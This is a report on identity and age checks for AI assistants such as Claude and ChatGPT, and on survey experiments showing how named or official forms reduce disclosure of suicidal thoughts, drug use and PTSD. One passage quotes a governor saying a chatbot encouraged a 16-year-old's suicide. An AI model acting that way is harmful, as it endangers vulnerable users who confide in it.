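# Identity verification and the disclosure of sensitive problems to AI assistants

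## What identity checks on AI assistants are

Companies that run AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun asking some users to prove their age or identity. Suppose a man opens Claude to write that he has been thinking about killing himself, but must first provide his passport and a live photograph of his face. He may do so and write what he intended, do so but write something milder, such as that he has been sleeping badly, or close the window. People tell assistants about suicidal thoughts, drug use, abuse at home and the wish to hurt someone, so the effect of an identity check on what they write matters to them and sometimes to others.

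Identity verification establishes which real person is behind an account, usually with a government document and a selfie. Age assurance covers any method of establishing that a user is above or below a certain age, from guessing based on how they use their account to inspecting their passport. People often confuse the two because a passport can serve either purpose. But a company can confirm that a user is over 18 without ever seeing their name, whereas verifying their identity requires the name or a way to get it.

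### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential

A conversation is anonymous if nobody, including the company that stores it, can link it to a person. It is confidential if the company can make the link but promises not to reveal it. It is pseudonymous if it is linked to a lasting account or nickname but not to a verified legal name.

In everyday speech, "anonymous" can mean any of these. Someone who signs in under an invented nickname and has never shown an identity document may feel anonymous, but the provider (the company that runs the assistant) can gather everything that account has ever written, and a single pasted CV attaches a name to the whole history. Confidentiality has a different weakness. The provider promises to protect the link between a user's identity and their conversations, but because that link exists, a court can order the provider to reveal it and thieves can steal it.

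### From no account to a verified document

Most people go through some of the following steps to use an assistant, listed roughly in order of effort for the user. A provider may skip or combine steps.

| Step | What the provider gets | Who can link a conversation to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No account | A network address and some details of the device | The user's internet company, if someone brings it the address and the time |
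| Email address | An address and a lasting history of conversations | The email company; the provider too, if the address contains a name |
| Phone number | A number that people seldom change | The phone company, which in many countries must record a legal name |
| Payment card | Billing details, directly or through a payment firm | The bank and the payment firm; usually the provider as well |
| Estimated age | An age or age category | Nobody new, though software has examined the user's face or habits |
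| Verified document | A result, and sometimes access to the document itself | The firm that checks the document; the provider, if it receives the name or can open the record |

Even the first row is not strictly anonymous, because two companies could combine what they know. Users can also undo their protection at every step by writing where they work or their daughter's name.

A payment card usually tells a company more about who a customer is than an email address does, but it may not establish the customer's age. In November 2025, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on adults whom ChatGPT had taken for minors, including a subscriber who wanted to know why his card payments had not counted as proof of age. By contrast, age estimation tells the provider something about a user's age without revealing the user's name, but it requires analysing the user's behaviour or face.

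Having an account with an AI assistant doesn't necessarily identify the user, since many accounts require only an email address. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) notes that anonymity in age checks may seem less necessary for services with which people have a long relationship, because users often have to identify themselves anyway. It adds that some of these services allow pseudonymous or anonymous access, and assistants are closer to this group. A user with suicidal thoughts who has given only an email address would lose most of his anonymity if he had to show a passport.

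### Anthropic: identity checks through Persona

Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its identity checks in a help page, *Identity verification on Claude*. Users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera in case the company asks for a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, student cards, bank cards or the digital licences that some states issue to phones. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic says it does not copy or store them, but can open the records on Persona's platform when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps the images, but the help page does not give the period. The company promises not to train its models on the data or share it for marketing, and to keep it confidential except when responding to valid legal process.

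By the definitions above, a verified Claude user's conversations are confidential at best. Another firm stores the passport photograph, but this makes little difference to the user because Anthropic has the conversations and can look up their name.

It is less clear who has to go through this. According to the help page, verification applies to "a few use cases", and a prompt may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 added a category called "Verification Data". According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change applies only to consumer accounts, not to businesses and developers on commercial terms. The trade publication Biometric Update noted that the policy refers to "certain circumstances" without specifying them. SC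 Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a much narrower account from a company spokesman, Michael Aciman, who said in June that the checks were for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal.

If Aciman's description still holds, the man in the example is unlikely to see the prompt. But the November 2026 version of the help page is broader than that description, and neither source specifies what gets an account flagged. A person deciding whether to write about violence or suicide therefore can't rule out that doing so will trigger the request.

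Some reasons for identity checks are unrelated to users' personal problems. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models of the time. Techzine reported that the company withdrew both models because it had no immediate way to verify who its users were. Estimating users' ages would not have helped, because age doesn't show whether someone is a foreign user.

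Anthropic checks age separately from identity, although press coverage has confused the two. Gizmodo called the Persona check, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an age-verification mechanism. Anthropic calls it identity verification and uses a different firm for age, Yoti, which can estimate a user's age from a selfie, according to SQ Magazine. Claude is for adults only. Some US states now require app stores to verify their customers' ages and pass the information to app developers, and Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the company uses this information to keep minors out. Because the app store does the checking in those cases, Anthropic doesn't need to see a document.

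### OpenAI: a predicted age, and a check for adults it misjudges

Anthropic has to exclude users under 18, but OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT and so has to sort its users by age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes software that looks at signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they are active and the account's age. If the software predicts that the person may be under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which handles some topics with extra care and reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic roleplay. This can happen to someone who gave an adult date of birth at sign-up.

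An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor gets an email inviting him to verify his age. He can decline and keep using the account with the teen protections on, unlike with a check that users must pass before they can chat. If he accepts, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. The document must show his full name, but he may cover its number. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, never the image, and that Persona deletes the image within seven days.

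The same outside firm, Persona, may check the same passport for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Persona can see a ChatGPT user's name for up to a week, and OpenAI says it does not learn the name from the check. Anthropic can access a Claude user's name for as long as it chooses. This access is the practical difference between identity verification and age assurance by document, but a user holding a passport up to a phone camera cannot see it.

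OpenAI predicts a user's age partly from the topics of their conversations, so what a person confides may affect whether they face an age check. The company stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, so an adult who dislikes having software draw conclusions about them from their conversations can end the age prediction by showing Persona their face or a document.

The age check is mandatory in some places. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says the law there requires users to verify their age before they continue, and it discusses Italy, where Persona does the checking. OpenAI also has a separate identity check. Its short page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that OpenAI occasionally asks users for a copy of a government document to make sure they are eligible for its services, and that it can make no exceptions. The page doesn't say how often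 this happens. A Chinese article, 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026), described a screenshot from June 2026 in which ChatGPT demanded a document and a live video of the user's face. The article concluded that the age of anonymous AI was ending, though a single screenshot is weak evidence for that.

### New York's law

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a New York law that gives providers a strong reason to check users' ages but does not require them to learn users' names. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. A provider may offer any of them to a user in the state only if the user is not a known minor and the provider has used a permitted method to determine that. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

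In practice, the second condition makes the restricted version the default for everyone. Gioino (2026), in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*, also reads the law as covering any user whose age the company has not confirmed. The Business Council, a New York business group, opposed an earlier version of the bill in its memorandum *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It objected that a duty to verify age contradicts a definition of "minor" that depends on the provider's actual knowledge. The final text still contains both provisions.

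The law is aimed at companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, but its definition covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. It exempts tools that companies use internally and narrow ones, such as customer service bots that can only discuss their subject. The law therefore seems to cover general assistants.

That matters for a person in distress, because he might want some of the twelve features. An assistant may not promote suicide or urge a user to keep secrets, but it also may not ask unprompted questions about his emotions that go beyond a direct response, or use what he told it about his mental health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this means that if a New York adult declines the age check and mentions suicide on Monday, the assistant must not draw on it on Tuesday. How strictly the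 state will apply such clauses is not yet known. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The law sets terms for the check that apply until the attorney general's detailed rules take effect. A user's own statement of his age counts only if he says he is a minor. The provider must offer more than one method, and at least one must either not require a government document or keep the user anonymous to the provider. A face scan would meet this requirement, as would a proof of age that reveals no name, so the law does not guarantee an anonymous option. The provider may use the data it collects only for the check and must delete it immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires keeping it.

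The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

### The federal bills

The GUARD Act would require age verification of everyone who uses an AI chatbot, K-12 Dive reported. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, and it has been waiting for a full Senate vote since May. The House passed its own package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). That package would have chatbots disclose that they are AI but would require age verification only for pornography, according to PYMNTS. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January.

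### Help and warning

When Hochul signed the New York law, she spoke of a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide. She said that he had told his parents nothing about what he intended, "but he had spoken to a chatbot about it", and that the chatbot had encouraged him.

A disclosure like his can bring the user help, such as a reply that steadies him, the number of a crisis line, or encouragement to tell his parents. It can also alert the provider that someone may be about to die or, in other cases, to kill. An earlier New York rule already connects the warning to help by requiring operators of companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct the user to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate's summary.

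An AI assistant can offer help in a conversation without knowing the user's name. A provider needs a name, or something close to it, to send help to an address, tell the police whom to look for, or keep a dangerous person from returning under a new account. Identity verification can make a warning more useful in those cases. But both the help and the warning depend on the user disclosing the problem. If a request for a passport stops him from doing so, he goes without the help and the provider has no warning to attach his name to.

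## Why people withhold, and experiments on who or what is asking

A passport request might stop someone from writing to an AI assistant about suicide, depending partly on what they fear. Survey researchers have studied such fears for about seventy years because many of the answers they get to questions about drugs, sex and crime are false.

*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) uses a scheme from Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski in which a question can be sensitive for three reasons. All three can apply to a question about cocaine. The question may intrude on a taboo subject, so that people resent it whatever their answer would be. People may fear that their answer will reach a third party, such as an employer or the police. Or the truthful answer may break a social norm.

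Intrusion matters less with an AI assistant, because users usually raise the subject themselves. They also have more reason to be candid than survey respondents, because they want something from the conversation, whereas a respondent gains little by admitting to cocaine use. The effects below may therefore differ in size for assistants, even if the same fears apply. But asking for a passport is itself intrusive, and the request can come before the user has had any help.

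### Being judged and being punished

Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, found survey evidence that people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties who might learn what they said. How much they misreport depends largely on the situation, including whether they have anything embarrassing to report.

An AI assistant eases the fear of being judged, since the user is typing to a program and not a person. An identity check doesn't change that, but it raises the fear of consequences, because it gives the company, and anyone who can obtain its records, a way to find the user. A woman who has just held her passport up to a camera may still find it easier to tell Claude about her drinking than to tell her doctor, but she may leave out that she drinks before driving her children to school.

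Researchers usually call the distortion in people's answers social desirability bias, meaning the tendency to under-report what others disapprove of and over-report what they approve of. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, find the term too narrow. Someone who hides his politics from an armed group is thinking about his safety, whatever the group's members may think of him as a person. They prefer "sensitivity bias", which covers both fears, and argue that it occurs only when four conditions hold together:

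1. The person has someone in mind while answering, such as the interviewer, a spouse or the government.
2. He believes that this someone could learn his answer, at least approximately.
3. He believes that they would prefer a particular answer.
4. He expects a cost if he gives a different one, which could be embarrassment, a fine, prison or violence.

An identity check mainly affects the second condition. A user who has given only an email address may assume that nobody could trace what he writes, and having to show a passport removes that assumption. The request may also affect the first condition by making him think of the police when he had not been thinking of anyone. But if his family and doctor already know about his suicidal thoughts and he sees no harm in others knowing, the check should change little. A father in a custody dispute has much more to lose. The effect of identity checks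 is therefore likely to vary widely between users, and an average could hide that variation.

The conditions concern what the person believes, which may be wrong. A user who cannot tell OpenAI's age check from Anthropic's identity check will presumably hold back equally from both companies' assistants, although only Anthropic's check gives the company access to his name.

Users may have good reason to be wary. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of misreporting, that the supposedly anonymous worker numbers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people take surveys for pay, could reveal who the workers were. They also cite a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth are together enough to identify 87 per cent of the US population. Someone who knows this might hesitate to write about their drug use even on an account without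 their name.

The same review adds that people may misreport to protect their self-image, even when they are certain that nobody can identify them. A man who cannot admit to himself that he hits his wife will not be much more candid with a chatbot than with a policeman, and whether he has shown a passport should make little difference to what he discloses.

### How much people hide

To estimate how much people withhold, Blair and colleagues compared three decades of list experiments, a method that hides individual answers, with answers to direct questions. In a list experiment, the researcher gives one random group a list of harmless statements, such as "I own a pet", and asks only how many are true. Another group gets the same list with a sensitive statement added. If the average count is 1.8 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about half the people in the second group must have counted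 the sensitive statement. The gap between these estimates and the direct answers was typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and in some areas close to zero.

Bursztyn and colleagues looked at studies that checked each person's answer against a record or test. In one, a study of businesses in Uganda, 85 per cent of tax evaders denied evading tax. According to a review cited by Blair and colleagues, between 30 and 70 per cent of people who tested positive for drugs in clinical tests under-reported their use.

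The two kinds of figure have different denominators. Let *p* be the share of people who have done something and *d* the share of those people who deny it. If nobody falsely confesses, a survey will underestimate the behaviour by *p* × *d*. Suppose that 5 per cent of an assistant's users have thought about suicide in the past month and that 60 per cent of them would hide it. The survey error is only 3 percentage points, which a pollster might accept. The figure that matters to a provider or a crisis service is the 60 per cent, because it is the share of people who might need help but would stay silent.

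In the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues checked, people who had done something others disapprove of often denied it, but people who had not done it rarely claimed they had. So when a change in the method of asking produces more admissions, most of the extra ones are probably true. Many of the experiments below depend on that assumption because the researchers had no records to check.

### Taking the interviewer away

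Survey researchers have long tested whether people admit more when no interviewer hears the answer. Tourangeau and Smith's *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996) compared three ways of conducting a survey among more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. In one group, an interviewer asked the questions and entered the answers on a computer. A second group read the questions on a screen and entered their own answers, and a third did the same while also hearing a recording of each question.

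More people admitted using illicit drugs when they answered by themselves, especially with the recording. The gap between men's and women's reported numbers of sexual partners also shrank. In a closed population, men's and women's counts of opposite-sex partners must add up to the same total, so a smaller gap suggests that some people were exaggerating less or leaving out fewer partners. The three groups had similar response rates, which makes it less likely that one mode attracted more candid people.

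Both fear and the answer options influenced what people reported. The researchers varied the options, and people reported fewer partners when these emphasised low numbers. Presumably some of them did not remember an exact figure and took the options as a hint about what was normal.

Tourangeau and Yan later reviewed seven comparisons of this kind. According to Gnambs and Kaspar, the median comparison found that people reported illicit drug use 1.3 times as often when they answered by themselves. If 10 in 100 people would admit drug use to an interviewer, about 13 would admit it on a form or a screen. This is a useful but modest gain for removing the listener altogether, and if the clinical figures above are right, many people who hide drug use would still hide it.

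Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about embarrassing parts of their studies, such as bad grades, and creditable ones, then checked the answers against university records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a human interviewer on the phone, an automated phone system or a website. Graduates who used the website made more embarrassing admissions than those who spoke to a human interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Results for the automated phone system fell in between.

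In that middle result, people were less forthcoming about their grades with a recorded voice on the phone than with a web page, even though a recording can't judge them. Speaking an answer may feel more exposed than typing it, or people may worry that somebody in the room will overhear. If so, users could be more guarded in an assistant's voice mode than in a typed chat, although the same machine is behind both.

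A Norwegian experiment by Kleven and Bergseteren (2023), which Bursztyn and colleagues describe, found a similar difference for something people like to claim. After the 2019 local election, the researchers randomly assigned people to a phone or web interview about whether they had voted. Over-reporting was 4.2 per cent by phone and 2.8 per cent online. Under-reporting, where voters said they had stayed at home, was 0.3 per cent in both groups. If people had just been more careless on the phone, both kinds of error should have been more common there.

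### Swapping paper for a screen

Paper forms and computers both let people answer without speaking to an interviewer. Gnambs and Kaspar tested whether people disclose more on a computer by pooling experiments from 48 samples, with 125,672 people and 460 comparisons. Researchers either assigned people randomly to paper or computer or had the same people use both. On average, people reported sensitive behaviour 1.19 times as often on a computer as on paper (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1.11 to 1.28).

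They call this figure an odds ratio, but they define it as the proportion admitting a behaviour on a computer divided by the proportion admitting it on paper. That is a ratio of proportions, which is easier to use. The label hardly matters for rare behaviour. If 10 per cent admit something on paper, a factor of 1.19 gives 11.9 per cent on a computer by their definition and 11.7 per cent as a true odds ratio. The difference is much larger if half admit it on paper, with 59.5 per cent by their definition and 54.3 per cent as a true odds ratio.

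The average also conceals differences between subjects, some of which are close to what people tell assistants.

| Subject | Examples | Comparisons | Computer reports divided by paper reports | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance use | Alcohol, cannabis, heroin | 300 | 1.17 | 1.07 to 1.26 |
| Sex | Specific practices, paying for sex | 51 | 1.29 | 1.12 to 1.51 |
| Delinquency | Carrying a weapon, shoplifting, assault | 53 | 1.14 | 0.98 to 1.35 |
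| Victimisation | Physical or sexual abuse, suicide plans or attempts | 56 | 1.07 | 0.96 to 1.20 |

Suicide and abuse are in the last row, where the gain is smallest and could well be zero. Two-thirds of the comparisons concern alcohol, tobacco and drugs, so the headline figure of 1.19 mostly reflects those topics and is a poor basis for predicting how many more people will mention suicidal thoughts to a machine. The researchers also left out studies of psychiatric patients with severe mental illness, and the median age in the samples was 19.

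Gnambs and Kaspar expected computers to help most with the most sensitive behaviour. To rank behaviours, they took a large survey of American teenagers and divided the number who skipped each question by the number who answered yes. Heroin and sexual abuse ranked high. A suicide plan or attempt ranked low, below alcohol, because few teenagers skipped that question relative to the number who said yes. As expected, the advantage of computers grew with sensitivity. Their statistical model predicted a factor of 1.63 for highly sensitive behaviour and 1.43 for less sensitive behaviour. For sexual abuse, however, the advantage was much smaller than its rank implied.

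Whether people answered alone made a larger difference. The model predicted a factor of 1.61 when they did and 1.18 when others were taking the survey nearby. Both predictions are for American samples in 2008, so they do not average to 1.19. A supervisor's presence made no reliable difference. Other respondents seem to have inhibited people more, perhaps because they were classmates who could glance at their answers.

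The higher figure seems more relevant because people usually talk to AI assistants alone. But it compares a computer with paper for people who were already alone, so it doesn't measure how much they would have told a person.

The advantage of computers also changed over time. In the American samples, the predicted factor fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005. Gnambs and Kaspar suggest that computers made surveys seem more important while the technology was new, and that the later rise came from the spread of web surveys. People's trust in AI assistants may also change as they get used to them or read about leaks. None of the pooled surveys dates from after 2010, and the computers in them mostly just recorded answers. An AI assistant also replies, and a disapproving reply may make users feel judged in a way that a form doesn't.

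### The null results

Two other meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) found no such advantage. Dodou and de Winter (2014) state their conclusion in their title, *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, by Gnambs and Kaspar themselves, compared paper with computers for scales that measure socially desirable answering, personality and psychopathology (symptoms of mental disorder). The overall effect was 0.01, practically zero. The psychopathology part alone covered 96 comparisons and 16,034 people.

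These findings contradict the 1.19 less than they seem to. Social desirability scales use questions about many small virtues, such as never being irritable, to measure how much people flatter themselves in general. Gnambs and Kaspar based the 1.19 on how many people admitted particular acts, many of them illegal. Someone might flatter himself equally on paper and on screen, yet be more willing to admit using cocaine when the answer disappears from view.

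For mental health, though, the null result on psychopathology is probably the better guide, and it fits the weak result for abuse and suicide in the table. Moving a symptom questionnaire from paper to screen does not seem to make people noticeably franker, so any advantage an assistant has over a doctor must come mostly from the absence of a human listener.

### Believing that nobody is listening

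Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency (2014) had a computer-generated figure interview people and varied whether they believed a human was controlling it. According to Gnambs and Kaspar's summary, people's responses depended on whether they believed a human was observing, not on whether one really was.

This is close to the situation of someone using an AI assistant, and closer than any comparison of paper with a screen. It suggests that the benefit could disappear even if the machine stayed the same. A user who learns that the provider's staff may read conversations flagged by its software has a human listener in mind again, even if the staff do not know his name. A warning about human review and a request for a passport could each make him hold back, and a provider that introduced both at once could not tell which was responsible.

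But merely telling people that someone is watching may have little effect. Bischof, Allinger and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Test of the Most Promising Method to Capture Social Desirability*, tried to make respondents in online surveys feel observed. People did not believe some versions, and when they did believe they were being observed, they gave the same answers as before, even on subjects that the researchers knew people misreport.

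A line in a privacy policy may fail in the same way, but people would probably believe a demand for a passport and a live photograph. Some people believed the claim and did not care. The four conditions suggest one explanation, which is that a stranger who reads a survey answer and can do nothing about it poses little risk to them. A provider that can call the police may differ in that respect.

### Who knows the name

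The experiments so far varied who or what received the answer, but rarely whether anyone could link it to a person. Kreuter and colleagues could match the graduates' answers with university records in all three groups, so those answers were at best confidential rather than anonymous. The Cook County researchers varied how people answered, but not whether they gave their names. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded any study that linked sensitive answers to identifiable people, leaving only anonymous surveys.

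They made the exclusion because earlier research indicated that computers have an advantage over paper only when people are anonymous. If that also holds for AI assistants, an identity check could remove part of their advantage. The graduates' survey suggests a less pessimistic conclusion, since removing the human interviewer still helped even though the researchers could match the answers. But it compared a website with a human interviewer, not with paper, and the graduates may not have been thinking about the matching when they answered. Bad grades also carry smaller penalties than drug use does.

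Even the advantage of computer surveys over paper ones may have little to do with names. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an experiment by DiLillo and colleagues (2006) in which people saw the two as equally anonymous but thought the computer better at keeping their answers from the people around them. Consistent with this, Aquilino and colleagues (2000) found that teenagers reported less drinking and drug use on paper when a parent was present, but that the parent's presence made no difference on a computer. A daughter might tell ChatGPT she is pregnant because her mother cannot read over her shoulder, without having thought about what OpenAI knows.

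A passport request would give her a new worry, and none of these experiments measured how large it would be. Some experiments have directly varied whether participants gave their names. *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires* varied both this and the medium.

### When the people asking can cut your income

One experiment on survey modes bears more directly on the fear of consequences, because its respondents depended on an institution that could punish them. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues (2000) compared four ways of asking by interviewing Dutch people whom the authorities had already caught committing welfare or unemployment benefit fraud. The interviewers did not know about the fraud, and the respondents did not know that the researchers knew. Anyone who denied the fraud therefore either was lying or did not regard their actions as fraud.

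The team's earlier paper, *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, describes the set-up more fully. The names came from three cities' records for 1991 to 1994, and every person had received a sanction or a cut in income. In 1995 the local social security department wrote to them, along with others it had not caught, about a study of how people on benefits make ends meet. The department, which they had reason to fear, promised that nobody would report their answers to it.

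The researchers randomly assigned people to an interviewer who asked directly, a computer on which they typed their answers, or one of two methods that disguised each answer. In one of the disguised methods, respondents rolled two dice that only they could see. They had to say yes if the total was 2, 3 or 4, say no if it was 11 or 12, and answer truthfully if it was anything from 5 to 10. Because the dice could require a yes, no one else could be sure that a particular yes was true.

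The researchers could still work out the group's rate. Under the dice rules, a respondent must say yes one time in six and answer truthfully three times in four. If π is the share who admit fraud when required to answer truthfully, the share of yes answers is 1/6 + 3/4 × π. For example, if 54 per cent said yes, π would be about 50 per cent.

Across the four methods, between 19 and 49 per cent admitted the fraud. The disguised methods drew many more admissions than either the interviewer or the computer. In Bursztyn and colleagues' chart of the results, the computer drew fewer than the interviewer, which is the opposite of the pattern for drug use. Removing the human listener seems to help little when the danger is that a department will stop your payments. Disguise helps because even someone who has your name and your answer cannot use them against you.

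Confusion could account for some of the disguised methods' apparent success. The respondents had below-average education, and relatively many were not native speakers of Dutch, so some may not have followed the rules. If everyone in the dice group had answered at random, half would have said yes, and the formula would have put admissions at 44 per cent. Random answers to the other disguised method, which used coloured cards, would have produced 50 per cent. The actual estimates from the disguised methods were around 50 per cent. Bursztyn and colleagues found that such methods perform poorly in many other settings. In experiments they cite by Coutts and Jann (2011), fewer than 23 per cent of people trusted the technique to keep them fully anonymous, although more than 79 per cent said they had completely understood the instructions.

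The computer's poor result does not depend on dice or cards, and it is more relevant to AI assistants. Like the Dutch computer, an assistant that asks for a passport involves no human listener, a promise of confidentiality, and a name on file with an organisation that the user may not trust. The resemblance is weaker for a man with suicidal thoughts, who has committed no crime and wants help, than for someone who wants to write about selling drugs.

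People can also avoid the question. The earlier Dutch paper describes a study by Elffers, Robben and Verlind (1989) of people who had been through the same kind of fraud case. Of those the researchers approached, 87 per cent did not take part, and 43 per cent of the rest denied the fraud. Only about 7 in every 100 people approached took part and admitted it. Many refusals must have had other causes, such as a dislike of surveys. But counting only the denials would have left out most of the people who did not admit the fraud. Similarly, a provider that looks only at the conversations of users who passed its identity check would miss people who avoided the check.

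The department had the names and addresses of the people in all four groups of the Dutch experiment, so the experiment cannot show how many more would have confessed anonymously.

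## Experiments on whether answers carry a name

Several researchers have put the same questions on two forms, only one of which asks respondents to identify themselves. The respondents were mostly soldiers, veterans and schoolchildren. They did not have to show a passport and were not writing to get help. But these studies resemble an identity check more closely than those that replaced an interviewer with a computer, because they vary whether the reader can identify the respondent.

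### A name on every other form

Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, surveyed British military personnel at bases in Iraq in early 2009. They alternately handed out two versions of a questionnaire, one that asked for the person's full name, date of birth, service number, unit and home address, and one that asked for nothing identifying. They promised everyone that the answers were confidential, that commanders would not see them, and that the researchers would not refer anyone for treatment. Of the 612 people they approached, 611 took part.

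The questionnaire included a checklist of symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and the researchers counted a score of 50 or more as probable PTSD. Five of the 294 people who gave their names reached that score (1.7 per cent), compared with 15 of the 311 who answered anonymously (4.8 per cent). If the anonymous figure is right, about two-thirds of people with probable PTSD hid it when the form asked for their name. That estimate is rough because only 20 people scored that high. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.1 to 8.6, so the effect could be very small or very large.

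The gap appeared only among people with many symptoms. About 8 per cent of each group scored between 30 and 39. But only 2.4 per cent of people whose answers carried a name scored between 40 and 49, just below the cut-off, compared with 5.8 per cent of those whose answers didn't.

On a second set of questions, about common mental disorders, 18.1 per cent of the named group and 22.9 per cent of the anonymous group reported symptoms. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the name had no effect. The gap is larger in percentage points than the one for PTSD, and the confidence interval includes a doubling of the odds. With about 300 people in each group, the researchers could easily miss a moderate difference in a common condition, even though they could detect a threefold difference in a rare one.

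Fear and colleagues found the contrast puzzling and suggested that military personnel may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness. Some of the other answers fit this explanation. When asked what would put them off seeking help, 46.6 per cent of the anonymous group said they would be seen as weak, compared with 34.2 per cent of the named group, and 41.6 per cent cited embarrassment, compared with 32.5 per cent. But around 41 per cent of each group said getting help would affect their career. Having their name on the form seems to have made people less willing to say they were ashamed, but no less willing to say they feared for their careers.

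Alternating the forms is not quite random assignment, although the researchers saw nobody swap them. They also compared many answers without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance. *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*, a later review, cites some supporting evidence from a pooled analysis of 19 studies of troops who had been to Iraq. In that analysis, anonymous surveys of infantry units found more PTSD than surveys that were not anonymous.

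### When the named form is official

The largest gaps come from the US Army, which requires soldiers returning from a deployment to complete its Post-Deployment Health Assessment under their own names. The form asks about depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts. In 2008, when a brigade was about to leave Iraq, Christopher Warner and colleagues invited 2,500 of its soldiers to answer some of the same questions anonymously as well, and 1,712 agreed.

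Warner's team published the results in 2011. On the official form, 1.2 per cent of soldiers admitted suicidal thoughts, compared with 4.7 per cent on the anonymous survey, according to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*. For depression or PTSD, the figures were 4.2 and 12.1 per cent. *Response bias, weighting adjustments, and design effects in the Army Study* (Kessler, Heeringa and colleagues, 2013) also gives figures for worries about losing control or hurting someone, which 3.4 per cent reported officially and 8.6 per cent anonymously. Interest in getting care was also higher on the anonymous survey, so some soldiers who wanted help did not ask the Army for it.

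The name was only one of several differences between the two forms. A health professional goes through the official answers with the soldier in person and can refer them for treatment, and the answers go into the soldier's medical record. The anonymous survey also removed several worries at once. Soldiers worried about their careers and about what their superiors and comrades would think. Many also believed that admitting a problem would delay their journey home, although a former Army psychiatrist told Psychiatric News that this was never official policy.

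The anonymous survey was also voluntary, so troubled soldiers may have been more likely to take part, but that can't explain the whole gap. At most about 42 of the 3,502 soldiers in the official screening (1.2 per cent) reported suicidal thoughts, compared with about 80 of the 1,712 who took the anonymous survey (4.7 per cent). Even if every soldier in the brigade with suicidal thoughts had volunteered, at least 38 of them must have said no on the official form, or had such thoughts only by the time of the anonymous survey.

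When Warner's team asked the soldiers directly, 20.3 per cent of those who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form. That is far fewer than the roughly two-thirds who seem not to have reported their problems on it. People may not know, or may not admit, how much they hold back, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask users what they would tell a chatbot under their own name.

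### The name and what follows from it

A later Army study, *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening* (Vannoy, Andrews and colleagues, 2017), asked soldiers about suicidal thoughts at a health reassessment after deployment. On an anonymous questionnaire, 5.1 per cent reported such thoughts. On a research questionnaire that the team could link to the soldier's health assessment, 3.0 per cent did. In the official assessment, 0.9 per cent did.

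The share of people reporting suicidal thoughts fell by 2.1 percentage points from the anonymous form to the linked one, and by another 2.1 points from the linked form to the official assessment. The second drop was proportionally larger. About 40 per cent of those who reported suicidal thoughts anonymously did not report them on the linked form, and 70 per cent of those who still did so on the linked form did not in the official assessment.

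These figures don't perfectly isolate the effect of the name. The official assessment was a spoken interview with a clinician, according to SPRC's *Underreporting of Suicidal Ideation among U.S. Army Personnel* (2018), so part of the second drop may come from speaking to a person. The timing and wording of the questions also differed. But the study gives the best available idea of how much a link to a person's records matters when the consequences are limited, and how much more people hide when somebody will act on the answer.

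Of the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts anonymously, 56.4 per cent had told nobody else. If an identity check kept someone like them from telling an AI assistant, often no friend or doctor would know.

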